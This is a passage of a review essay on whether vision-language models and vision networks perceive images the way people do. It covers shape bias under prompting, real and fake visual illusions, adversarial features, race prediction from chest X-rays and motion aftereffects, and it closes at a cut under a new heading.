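The hand-written prompts might have been poor, so Gavrikov and colleagues had a second language model search for better ones. It wrote a prompt, was given the resulting accuracy and shape bias, and tried again. Its prompts shifted responses towards texture more than the hand-written ones did, and towards shape about as much. On InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias was 68 per cent with the neutral prompt, and other prompts moved it as low as 49 or as high as 72 with little effect on accuracy. The search was scored on the same images as the final test, so the effect is probably smaller on new images.

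Instructions do not fully control people's responses either. In the original experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to name the texture and ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent, down from 96 per cent. Changing the image has a much larger effect than changing the prompt. When Gavrikov and colleagues added noise to the images, InternVL's shape bias rose to 91.7 per cent, and when they cut the images into small pieces and shuffled them, it fell to 6.1 per cent. Both changes made the model less accurate.

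### Where the other reading goes

In most vision-language models, an encoder such as CLIP turns the image into embeddings, and a language model combines these with the prompt to write an answer. A prompt can lead the model to use the texture in its answer only if the embeddings contain information about it.

Gavrikov and colleagues compared several models with their own encoders, used alone as classifiers. The error consistency between a model and its encoder was never above 0.79, and their shape bias differed by up to 9.5 points in one direction and 7.4 in the other. The language model therefore changes which cue determines the answer, and the encoder's output must contain information about both. The three models whose answer probabilities they examined gave nearly all the probability to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture on only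 17.7 per cent of the images. They conclude that the language model suppresses the cue that doesn't determine the answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because a near-certain answer doesn't show at which stage the other cue was suppressed.

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, looked inside a model for both readings of ambiguous pictures, such as a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The model, LLaVA-1.6, described 83 of these pictures 40 times each. For ten of them, at least 95 per cent of the descriptions named neither reading. For example, it described a cube that could be seen from above or below as just "a wireframe drawing of a cube". When Agate asked which of the two readings was correct, the model chose one for all ten pictures. These answers alone prove little, because a model that was guessing would also choose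 one, and the answers for three cubes split about evenly.

The stronger evidence comes from the encoder. Agate used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an embedding into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features responded to plain pictures of ducks and others to plain pictures of rabbits. Both sets were active on all 12 duck-rabbits, and both readings were active on 50 of the 69 ambiguous pictures that Agate could test. The total is weaker evidence than it looks, because a set counted as active if it exceeded its median level on pictures of the other animal. By that standard, up to half of all plain duck pictures would also count as containing a rabbit. But chance is very unlikely to produce 12 out of 12.

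Strengthening the rabbit features inside the encoder raised the share of "rabbit" captions for the duck-rabbits to a third. The same method never made the model name either reading of a drawing that can be seen as a young or an old woman, although both readings seemed to be active in the encoder for seven of the eight versions. A reading can therefore be present in the encoder and still not reach the answer. (*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a similar intervention for objects in unusual colours. It calculates the average difference between a model's internal states for altered pictures, such as a blue banana, and for ordinary ones.)

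### Actual and apparent features

Illusions are a cleaner test of this view than the hybrids, because each question has a definite answer. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, distinguish an image's actual features from its apparent features, the ones it seems to have. The two match in an ordinary picture but differ in an illusion.

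Earlier benchmarks had one question about each illusion and one accepted answer. If a model answered that one of two circles was bigger, it might have been fooled or have taken the question to be about appearance. Pictures of three-dimensional scenes added a second ambiguity, because a question about size could refer to the picture or to the objects in it. In one picture, several cars take up equal areas but the furthest looks largest. The accepted answer was that they are all the same size. But a distant car that fills as much of the picture as a near one must be larger, so "the furthest" is also correct if the question is about the cars themselves.

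Shinozaki and colleagues used flat figures and asked about each one twice. One prompt asked what features the figure actually has, and the other asked how it "appears subjectively to you". They also made fake illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an equal one surrounded by large circles. In the fake version, the circle really is bigger. The final set had 28 genuine illusions, 28 fake ones and 56 control images without the surrounding elements. Fifty-two people checked a sample, and one figure was dropped because only 28.9 per cent of them saw the illusion.

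The table shows how often both answers were right. The human column uses people's most common answer.

| Images | GPT-4o (per cent) | Claude 3.5 (per cent) | People (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 75.0 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Fake illusions | 14.3 | 0 | 100 |

On the genuine illusions, the models seem to understand the figures about as well as people do. People's mistakes were all about the actual features. The second row covers only the fake versions of figures that each model had got right (21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude). The models usually answered that one circle appears bigger but both are the same size, which is true of the famous figure but not of the fake version.

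Memory of the famous figure may not explain all of this. When the surrounding circles were removed from the fake illusions, leaving two plainly unequal circles, GPT-4o got both answers right 52.4 per cent of the time and Claude only 11.8 per cent. Claude may just have tended to call things equal. Both models are now old, and the test was small.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a larger test of 15 models and 27 illusions. GPT-5 was right on 91.7 per cent of the standard figures but on only 4.5 per cent of versions in which the lines or circles actually differed. Removing the misleading elements from the altered versions raised accuracy to 52.2 per cent. An answer counted as right only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly, for example "Are they different?" as well as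 "Are they the same?"

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore its prior knowledge and compare carefully. The table shows how this instruction changed accuracy on size illusions.

| Model | Standard figures (points) | Altered figures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −84.3 | +64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −19.0 | +28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −18.2 | +21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +26.5 | +13.3 |

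Every model improved on the altered figures, but 12 of the 15 got worse on the standard ones. Sun and colleagues take GPT-5's gain as evidence that it can see the difference when it stops relying on memory. But GPT-5 also lost 84 points on the standard figures, which left it right about at most 16 per cent of them. It could have produced much the same result by switching from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different", without comparing the two shapes any better. Users also cannot pick the better prompt without already knowing whether the shapes are equal.

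Drawing alignment marks and grids on the image had the reverse effect, raising accuracy on the standard figures by 6.2 points on average and lowering it on the altered ones by 6.9.

### The instruction ladder

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, varied the wording more systematically, with newer models. The study used 25 illusions, each drawn in a normal version, a reversed version and a control version, with four drawings of each. Every image came with eight kinds of prompt, called rungs. For the Müller-Lyer figure they were:

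| Rung | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that one line is slightly longer, then "which line looks longer?" |
| 0 | Only "Which line looks longer?" |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | "Which line is actually longer?" |
| 3 | The information that the figure is an illusion |
| 4 | The kind of illusion |
| 5 | The name of the illusion |
| 6 | The true answer, then "which line looks longer?" |

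Every rung except rung 2 asked how the picture looks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each answered both with and without thinking, which made four settings. With three wordings of each prompt and 16 repetitions, each setting produced 115,200 answers, for a total of 460,800.

Asking for the physical fact nearly removed the illusion answers, which made up 13 per cent of Haiku's answers without thinking, 3 per cent with thinking, and under 1 per cent of Sonnet's in both settings. When the prompt gave the true answer and then asked about appearance, the shares without and with thinking were 71 and 81 per cent for Haiku, and 89 and 87 per cent for Sonnet. Naming the illusion or its kind did not reduce the illusion answers either.

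If the question sets the target, this persistence is a success. A person who knows that the lines are equal should still say that one looks longer. The warning on rung 1 reduced illusion answers, especially with thinking, but it is hard to say whether that was an improvement, because "Don't be fooled" followed by "which looks longer?" leaves it unclear which answer the user wants.

### Why the reversed and control images matter

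A high share of illusion answers can be misleading. The phrase "Even so, which line looks longer?" practically invites the model to pick a line, and a model might simply prefer the word "top". In the reversed version, the arrowheads are swapped so that the illusion favours the other line. Watanabe then counted only the answers that named a side:

D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other)

Here n_illusion is the number of answers naming the side that the illusion favours, and n_other is the number naming the other side. Suppose a model sees 100 normal and 100 reversed images and always answers "top". If the illusion favours the top line in the normal images, 100 answers match the illusion and 100 do not, so D is 0.5. A model that always picks the side the arrowheads favour has a D of 1.

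When the prompt stated the truth, the average D was 0.85 for Sonnet with thinking and 0.77 for Haiku with thinking. For Haiku without thinking it was 0.55, close to the score for a fixed preference, so most of its illusion answers depended little on the arrowheads or their equivalents.

Twelve of the illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle, and reversing them does not change the expected answer. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusions. If a model gives the illusion answer on 90 per cent of the illusions and 85 per cent of the controls, only 5 percentage points can depend on what causes the illusion in people.

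The models failed this test on four figures in every setting. In the Kanizsa triangle, discs with notches facing inwards make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. The control turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported one 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The other three figures were the Fraser spiral, whose circles look like a spiral, and two patterns that seem to move, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern. In a check before the main study, summaries of the models' thinking named the illusion and its typical answer before the models gave that answer.

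The fifth case was the rotating snakes, a still image that seems to turn. All the settings nearly always described the control as rotating too. But at the neutral rung, when Sonnet with thinking named a direction, it gave the one people would see in 99 per cent of answers, and it changed direction when the pattern was reversed. Haiku gave the same direction whatever the picture showed. So Sonnet could have said the figure moves because it recognised the illusion, but its answer about the direction had to depend on the drawing.

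Even after the prompt had stated the truth, the answers depended on the drawing for 16 of the 25 illusions with Sonnet thinking and for only 6 with Haiku not thinking. On rung −1, where the prompt's statement was false, Sonnet mostly named the line that the prompt had called longer when it was shown control images. On the illusions, its answers usually contradicted the statement and followed the illusion.

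Watanabe's study had no human participants and took the expected direction of each illusion from the literature. Watanabe also notes that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, so the results do not show that anything looks longer to the models.

The success of the physical question is also open to doubt. In the illusion images used for comparison questions, the two sides were always physically equal. Real differences of 10 per cent appeared only in control images, where nothing interfered with the comparison. Haiku without thinking got those right 77 per cent of the time, and the models were nearly always right in the other settings. But a model could also pass on rung 2 by recognising the Müller-Lyer figure and recalling that its lines are equal. Testing the newer models on unequal lines with the arrowheads left on, like the fake illusions that GPT-4o got wrong, would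 show whether they compare the lines.

### A line that seems to hit the wrong dot

One way to rule out memory is to use an illusion that few people have written about. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*. Their figure has a short slanted line inside a circle and a column of 11 dots on the far side of the picture. The line points at the top dot, but people tend to think it would hit a lower one. Four models never correctly named the figure in 80 trials, although the three commercial ones usually recognised the classic illusions.

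Five models and 131 people said which dot the line would hit, counting from the top in some trials and from the bottom in others. The table gives the average answers of the people and four of the models.

| Observer | Counted from the top | Counted from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 |
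| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models share the human bias, but the design makes this hard to establish. The correct dot is at the very top, so any mistake, even from a blind guess, is in the direction of the human bias. If an observer picks one dot, the counts from the two ends should add up to 12. Sonnet's add up to 8.27 because it answered "about the fourth" whichever end it counted from. That looks more like a tendency to give a certain number than a misjudged line.

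In the study of Qwen's internals, a simple linear model could estimate the line's angle from the encoder's output to within about 2.4 degrees, and the position of the correct dot with an error of less than one dot. The encoder's output therefore contained enough information for a nearly correct answer, and the error arose later.

To find out where, Watanabe and colleagues started Qwen's answer with "The line would hit the" and checked which digit ranked highest at each of the language model's 64 layers. The correct digit, 1, led from roughly layer 35 to layer 45, and its probability peaked between 0.4 and 0.5. In the late layers, 5 overtook it. When the answer instead began "The topmost dot is the", 1 kept its lead through the last layer. The researchers suggest that the late layers replace a correct estimate with a human-like one when the model has to make a visual judgement.

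The late change is clear, but it is less certain that the middle layers had identified the correct dot. The correct answer was 1 in every trial, so those layers may favour 1 for some other reason. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future tests put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

They then tried to correct the answer with prompts. Each row is an average of 20 answers, counted from the top.

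| Addition to the prompt | Average answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.45 |
| The name of the illusion | 5.35 |
| An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and use the geometry | 5.20 |
| An instruction to reason visually, step by step | 5.10 |
| A hint against the usual mistake | 4.20 |
| The correct answer | 1.35 |

Only giving away the answer worked, which doesn't help someone who doesn't already know it. The average stayed between 5.5 and 6.4 with another 390 opening sentences, such as ones that described the observer as a sniper or an octopus, or the surroundings as foggy.

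All of these prompts also told Qwen to answer from "visual impression alone" and not to measure, so even when Qwen was asked for geometry, it was also asked for an impression. The experiment shows that many added sentences fail to override that fixed instruction, but not what Qwen would do if a user asked only for the physical answer.

### Changing the picture as well as the prompt

When prompting alone is not enough, changing the image can make the question easier to answer. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, for a competition that mixed standard illusions with altered ones. Their system uses keywords in the question to classify the illusion as one of seven types, then edits the image and adds a prompt written for that type. Claude Opus 4.6 answers five times, and the system takes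 the majority answer.

To compare two circles, for example, the program removes everything around them, flips one half of the picture and lays it over the other. If the sizes differ, a ring appears around the edge, and the prompt instructs the model to check for it. In the Poggendorff illusion, a slanted line passes behind a bar and its two ends seem not to line up. The program fits a straight line to one end and draws it across the bar, so the model only has to detect whether this line meets the other end.

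The system was right on 98.6 per cent of the standard images and 82.4 per cent of the altered ones, an average of 90.5 per cent on the 630 test images. Zha and colleagues also compared it with simpler methods on a small sample that people had checked.

| Method | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 62.8 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 68.6 |
| General sharpening and contrast | 74.5 |
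| Full system | 98.4 |

The best method that changed only the prompts or combined several answers scored 72.6 per cent, and even crude image editing beat it. But prompts mattered a good deal once the image had been edited. On the full test, adding the special prompts and voting raised accuracy from 73.1 to 90.5 per cent. Voting added only about 3 points on the small sample, so most of the gain probably came from the prompts.

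Some of those prompts do not help the model see anything. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the system did not alter the picture and told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". That makes "equal" the default answer, which is correct for the standard figures and may be one reason for the lower score on the altered ones.

Someone also has to prepare the system for each type of illusion in advance. Once the program has fitted and extended a line, the model has little left to do. In the competition, the model had to make the final judgement, but elsewhere an engineer could calculate where the line goes without the model.

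### Descriptions that avoid the illusion

Users often ask for a description instead of a comparison. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 real photographs that tend to mislead people, such as a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. They asked models to describe them without further instructions, and sorted the descriptions into those that matched the human misperception, those that matched the physical scene, and neutral ones.

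About 30 to 60 per cent of the descriptions were neutral, depending on the model. According to Zhao and colleagues, most of these ignored the illusion and made safe statements about less important parts of the picture. They suspect that training rewards such answers for containing no mistakes, and suggest asking about the central content so that models cannot avoid it.

A "neutral" description can offer both possibilities rather than avoid the question, as in the example that Zhao and colleagues print. That may be the best answer available if the user has not said which reading they want. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the neutral descriptions were of this kind.

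Direct questions drew more out of the models, but not reliably. When asked whether something was really in the photograph, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 64.5 per cent. Thinking raised these scores to 67.8 and 68.2 per cent, but lowered the largest Qwen3.5 model's score from 68.0 to 64.7 per cent.

### What a prompt can correct

A prompt selects among the readings a model can already give. It can therefore correct a misreading that comes from answering the wrong question, as when a user wants the lengths of two lines and the model reports how they look, but it cannot supply a comparison the model is unable to make. A prompt can also fail when the information is somewhere inside the model. Qwen's encoder registered the angle of the line, but none of the tested instructions brought it into the answer.

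The user also has to know which question to ask. In everyday speech, "Which one looks longer?" often means "Which one is longer, as far as you can tell?" A user who does not suspect an illusion has no reason to word the question carefully. For example, someone who has mistaken the painted convertible for a real one will not ask whether it is a painting.

A model could deal with this by giving both answers whenever they differ, for example that the left circle looks bigger but the two are equal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could produce that sentence, but they also produced it when the left circle really was bigger, so a user could not tell from the wording whether the circles were equal.

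## The view that machines need not see as people do

A system that only has to measure two circles needs no information about which one looks bigger to people. Some researchers argue more broadly that a model is not faulty just because it sees differently from people, since human vision suits human bodies and needs, and machines have different sensors and tasks. On this view, if a model misses a tumour, that error can be described without reference to human perception.

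This view goes beyond preferring true labels to human opinions. It also holds that a model need not use the same cues as people to reach the right label. Even researchers who train models on human judgements accept part of this view. The AligNet paper, for example, cautions against copying human imperfections.

### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations change patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see. Researchers had previously explained such failures mostly as statistical accidents.

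They define a feature as any rule f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

E stands for the average over images. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after the most damaging alteration δ from a permitted set, such as changes too small for people to notice:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

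Suppose dogs have the label +1 and cats −1, and a network can use ear shape or a faint pattern in the pixels.

| Feature | Average of y · f(x) | Largest loss from an invisible alteration | Average after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Faint pattern | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Both features help with ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make the faint pattern point to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels.

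To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the invisible evidence matched the labels:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked a class at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the photograph very slightly, so that an ordinary trained network labelled it "cat". People would still see a dog.
3. They recorded "cat" as its label.
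4. They trained a new network on the resulting images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 per cent, and from a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (per cent) | Restricted ImageNet (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
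| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

With the fixed rule, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship", so a network that learned what dogs look like from this set would call an ordinary dog a cat. The network still labelled 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, which it could do only by learning from the faint alterations. This version also answers the objection that the alterations might add a little visible evidence for the new label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence can account for a small part of the accuracy when the labels are random.

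Different networks seem to find the same patterns in the photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the fixed-rule images, the designs that learned most from them were also the ones most easily fooled by alterations made for the original network. However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in a particular set of weights. So a model's odd answer doesn't always mean it has detected something people missed.

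### Perceivers with different needs

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation of why a machine might find useful patterns that people don't see. It draws on the biological idea of an Umwelt, the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet markings on flowers that are invisible to people, but they do not see red. According to the hypothesis, what a system represents depends on its senses, body, goals, surroundings and energy supply. For a neural network, the corresponding constraints are its architecture, training data and training objective.

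Bosch and colleagues expect systems to agree only partly, sharing representations where their constraints overlap. The rival theory, which they call Universality, is that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same representation of the world, so any differences are noise or incomplete learning. Bosch and colleagues point out that more detail is not always better. An animal that waited for a sharp image of an approaching predator might react too late, and processing the whole visual field as finely as its centre would take a brain about ten times as large. Similarly, a network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to detect tumours pick out different features, and neither has a better model of the world.

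The evidence is strongest for animals. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor and people have three, and migratory birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. It is harder to argue that networks differ from people for equally good reasons. Bosch and colleagues treat the preference of many networks for texture as a solution suited to their constraints, but a difference can be systematic without being useful. A network that recognises cows by the grass under them has adapted perfectly to its training photographs and fails at the beach. (One of their examples of differences between people, that some illusions vary between cultures, is itself in dispute.)

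Bosch and colleagues also say that current models mostly have a human-centred Umwelt. People took the training photographs, named the categories and chose the tasks. The agreement between models and brains may therefore reflect the narrow range of models tested. Bosch and colleagues propose training models on more varied data, including smell and echolocation. They aim to explain brains and do not say what engineers should build. If the hypothesis is right, though, it gives some support to both sides, because a machine that inspects circuit boards has little reason to see as people do, while human needs are among the constraints on a machine that works for people.

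### Reading what specialists cannot

Medical images provide the most practical examples. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina any better than chance. Neural networks can, and researchers usually report their performance as an AUC. This is the probability that the model puts a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* gives AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97 for two earlier networks. The figure depends on the patients and the images. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained only 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a varied group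 of clinic patients.

The machine's success has since led researchers to some of the differences between the photographs, which people can measure themselves. A formula using known measurements, such as the shape of the optic disc and the position of an artery, reached about 0.78 in young adults.

Nobody has managed this for the most troubling example, the prediction of race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. On collections from other hospitals, the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. They define race as a social, political and legal category, and say that radiologists widely believe it is almost impossible to identify from such images. They did not test radiologists, so the claim that people can't identify race from these images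 rests on that belief.

They then looked for the cue by giving models only part of the information.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas dimmed, to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of the obvious explanations predicted nearly as well as the X-ray itself. One result suggests that disease plays some part, since a network trained on images balanced for disease reached only 0.75, but balancing may also have left fewer images to learn from. Filtering didn't isolate the cue either. Networks did well on images filtered to leave only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

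The cue also has no clear location. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and training on a single square gave AUCs between 0.60 and 0.88.

### Checking a model that uses hidden cues

The X-ray study shows that a machine can detect something people apparently cannot. It also supports the main objection to letting machines see differently from people, which is that people have to predict and check what these systems do. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a diagnostic model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same X-rays would not be able to tell.

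In the preprint, Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze it and fitted a new last layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The embedding therefore contained information about race, but the original last layer may have made little use of it, so the study does not show that diagnostic models use race to detect disease. They cite earlier studies that found unequal error rates between racial groups, and suggest that hidden recognition of race could be one cause.

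A hospital could still detect the failure that Banerjee and colleagues describe by comparing the model's diagnoses with confirmed ones for each group of patients. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits and ask for datasets to include self-reported race to make them possible. Auditing works even if nobody knows what information the model uses, but it requires confirmed diagnoses, enough patients in each group and someone who thinks to compare those groups. It also finds the problem only after the model has made the mistakes.

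Explaining a model's answers does not make up for its reliance on patterns people cannot perceive. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of such a model can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. A heat map over an X-ray, for example, might look convincing to a doctor because it leaves out the patterns the model used.

### Patterns that hold in only one place

Invisible patterns may also be unreliable. Those in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues are fragile by definition, because an alteration too small to notice can reverse what they indicate. This matters most when someone has a reason to deceive the model. The patterns did help with ordinary photographs, which contain no deliberate alterations.

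But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. The experiment shows that the patterns are more than quirks of the training images, but not whether they would hold in photographs taken with a different camera or in a different country. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes how useful the patterns are, arguing that if invisible features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose embeddings from them alone.

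Medicine has clear cases of models learning patterns tied to one source of data. The pneumonia network recognised hospitals, and *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for predicting COVID-19 that had learned which institution an image came from. Something similar may explain part of the result on race. According to *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), the settings used to take an X-ray affect how well a model recognises race, and correcting for them makes models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

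One response is to accept that such patterns are local. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the researcher Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough. A pattern that holds only in one hospital is then useful there, though it may stop holding when the hospital buys a new scanner.

Engineers can also remove the fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained features used by a network already trained to resist alterations. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was much harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues describe resistance to small alterations as a human preference that engineers impose on the model, and note that it can reduce accuracy.

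### Illusions as by-products of useful computation

Some human visual illusions may come from useful computations, which machines would have more reason to copy than mere inaccuracies. In the flash-lag illusion, an object that flashes beside a moving one seems to lag behind it. *Macaque Monkeys Perceive the Flash Lag Illusion* (Subramaniyan, Ecker and colleagues, 2013) discusses the possibility that the brain is compensating for delays in its own signals. A robot would need some compensation too, but its delays are different, so the right amount might not produce the human illusion.

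The motion aftereffect is another candidate. After someone stares at a waterfall, a still scene seems to drift upwards. *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* explains that the cells responding to the water become less sensitive, which leaves them at a disadvantage to other cells when the motion stops. The benefit is that vision keeps adjusting to its surroundings. *The Role of Bottom-Up and Top-Down Cortical Interactions in Adaptation* proposes that such adjustment helps people get used to distorting lenses.

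In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks share this effect. They used 40 pictures of objects such as a bear or a chair. In an online experiment, 22 people watched stripes drift to the right and another 22 watched stripes drift to the left, for 30 seconds at first and then for 3 seconds before each picture. The picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and they clicked where its centre had been. Another 35 people did the task without the stripes.

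People who had seen rightward motion placed the objects an average of 0.20 degrees of visual angle further left than people who had seen no stripes. Those who had seen leftward motion placed them 0.13 degrees further right. The total difference of 0.33 degrees is about 4 per cent of the picture's width. Vertical positions did not change, as expected with sideways motion. Each group contained different people, and the statistical tests treated the 40 pictures as the sample, so differences between the groups could account for some of the shift.

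Yakubovskaya and colleagues also used electrodes to record activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, in two macaques. They fitted a linear formula that estimated an object's position from this activity, then applied the same formule after the monkeys had watched moving stripes. The estimate moved 0.71 degrees left after rightward motion and 0.14 degrees right after leftward motion, though the second shift was not statistically different from zero. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, so the study shows a change in their brain activity but not where they saw the object.

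The study covered nine networks. A network that processes one picture at a time cannot show the effect, because earlier pictures cannot influence its answer. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore made the activity in five such networks fade during the simulated motion, at rates measured in the monkeys' neurons. They also tested SlowFast, which learned from videos, and ConvRNN, which has feedback connections. The table shows the average position after leftward motion minus the average after rightward motion.

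| Observer | Difference in position (degrees) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33 |
| Macaque brain activity | 0.84 |
| Five picture networks with fading | −0.0002 to 0.0018 |
| SlowFast | 0.019 |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016 |

Fading made the networks' position estimates less consistent but did not shift them in the right direction. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that the networks lack both a link between motion and form processing and a way for recent motion to change the sensitivity of some units more than others. The researchers could produce the shift by applying a transform fitted to the monkeys' responses before and after the motion. This shows that a network's features can represent the shift, but the transform was fitted to data that already contained it, so the result doesn't explain how a network could develop the shift.

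Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), based on material from York University, presents the illusion as a sign of efficient computation that human-compatible machines ought to share. The experiment does not establish this. Nautilus' *Human Vision Has Quirks That AI Can't Match* points out that the effect was very small and that nobody has shown that adding it would improve a network. A robot arm picking up the object would do better without the shift.

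An older experiment more directly supports the idea that an illusion can be a by-product, in this case of learning to predict. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* describes a network, PredNet, that was trained only to predict the next frames of videos. When given repeated copies of the still "rotating snakes" picture, it predicted frames in which the snakes turned, but only after training on about 400,000 frames or more. Discover's *Optical Illusions Can Trick Artificial Intelligence, Just Like They Fool Us* adds that the network predicted no motion for a version of the picture that doesn't fool people.

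The cause may still differ from the human one. In the same article, the neuroscientist Susana Martínez-Conde says that people see the snakes turn only if their eyes move, and PredNet has no eyes. The illusion also varies with age. In one study, everyone in a group averaging about 23 years old saw the motion, compared with 16 per cent of a group averaging 74. An engineer who wanted to reproduce the illusion would have to choose which group to match.

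### When each side has the better case

The case for letting machines see differently is strongest when someone can check the answer without relying on human perception. For example, a patient's sex is in the medical record, and the length of a line can be measured with a ruler. If a model passes such checks on new data from the place where it will be used, and for each group of people it will affect, requiring it to use human cues may only make it less accurate.

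Many answers are harder to check. A doctor may have to decide on treatment months before anyone can confirm the diagnosis, and some diagnoses are never confirmed. The doctor can examine a shadow on the lung that a model points to, but if the model relies on a pattern people cannot see, the doctor can judge it only by its past record. Even an excellent record is weak evidence about a patient unlike the earlier ones. In such cases it can be worth giving up some accuracy for a model that uses cues the doctor can see.

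Even when an answer is easy to check, it matters whether a person has to act on it. A car's infrared camera can detect a pedestrian whom the driver cannot see, and it would be foolish to limit the camera to what the driver can see. A car that brakes by itself needs only the pedestrian's position, but one that has to warn the driver also needs an estimate of what the driver can see, because "watch out for the pedestrian" is little help to someone whose view of the road looks empty.

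## Whether the gap closes without training on human judgements

Training on human judgements may be needed only until models improve enough to agree with people without it. If so, engineers could wait for better models instead of collecting millions of odd-one-out choices. This kind of improvement has already happened in scene description, where recent models make almost none of the errors that Murlidaran and Eckstein found in older ones.

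People contribute to every model's training in some way, such as by taking photographs, writing captions or choosing labels. The dispute is about whether closing the gap also requires training on their answers to questions about how images look or which ones belong together. Improvements to models include larger networks, more data and different training objectives, and these do not all have the same effect on the gap.

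### Size, data and objective

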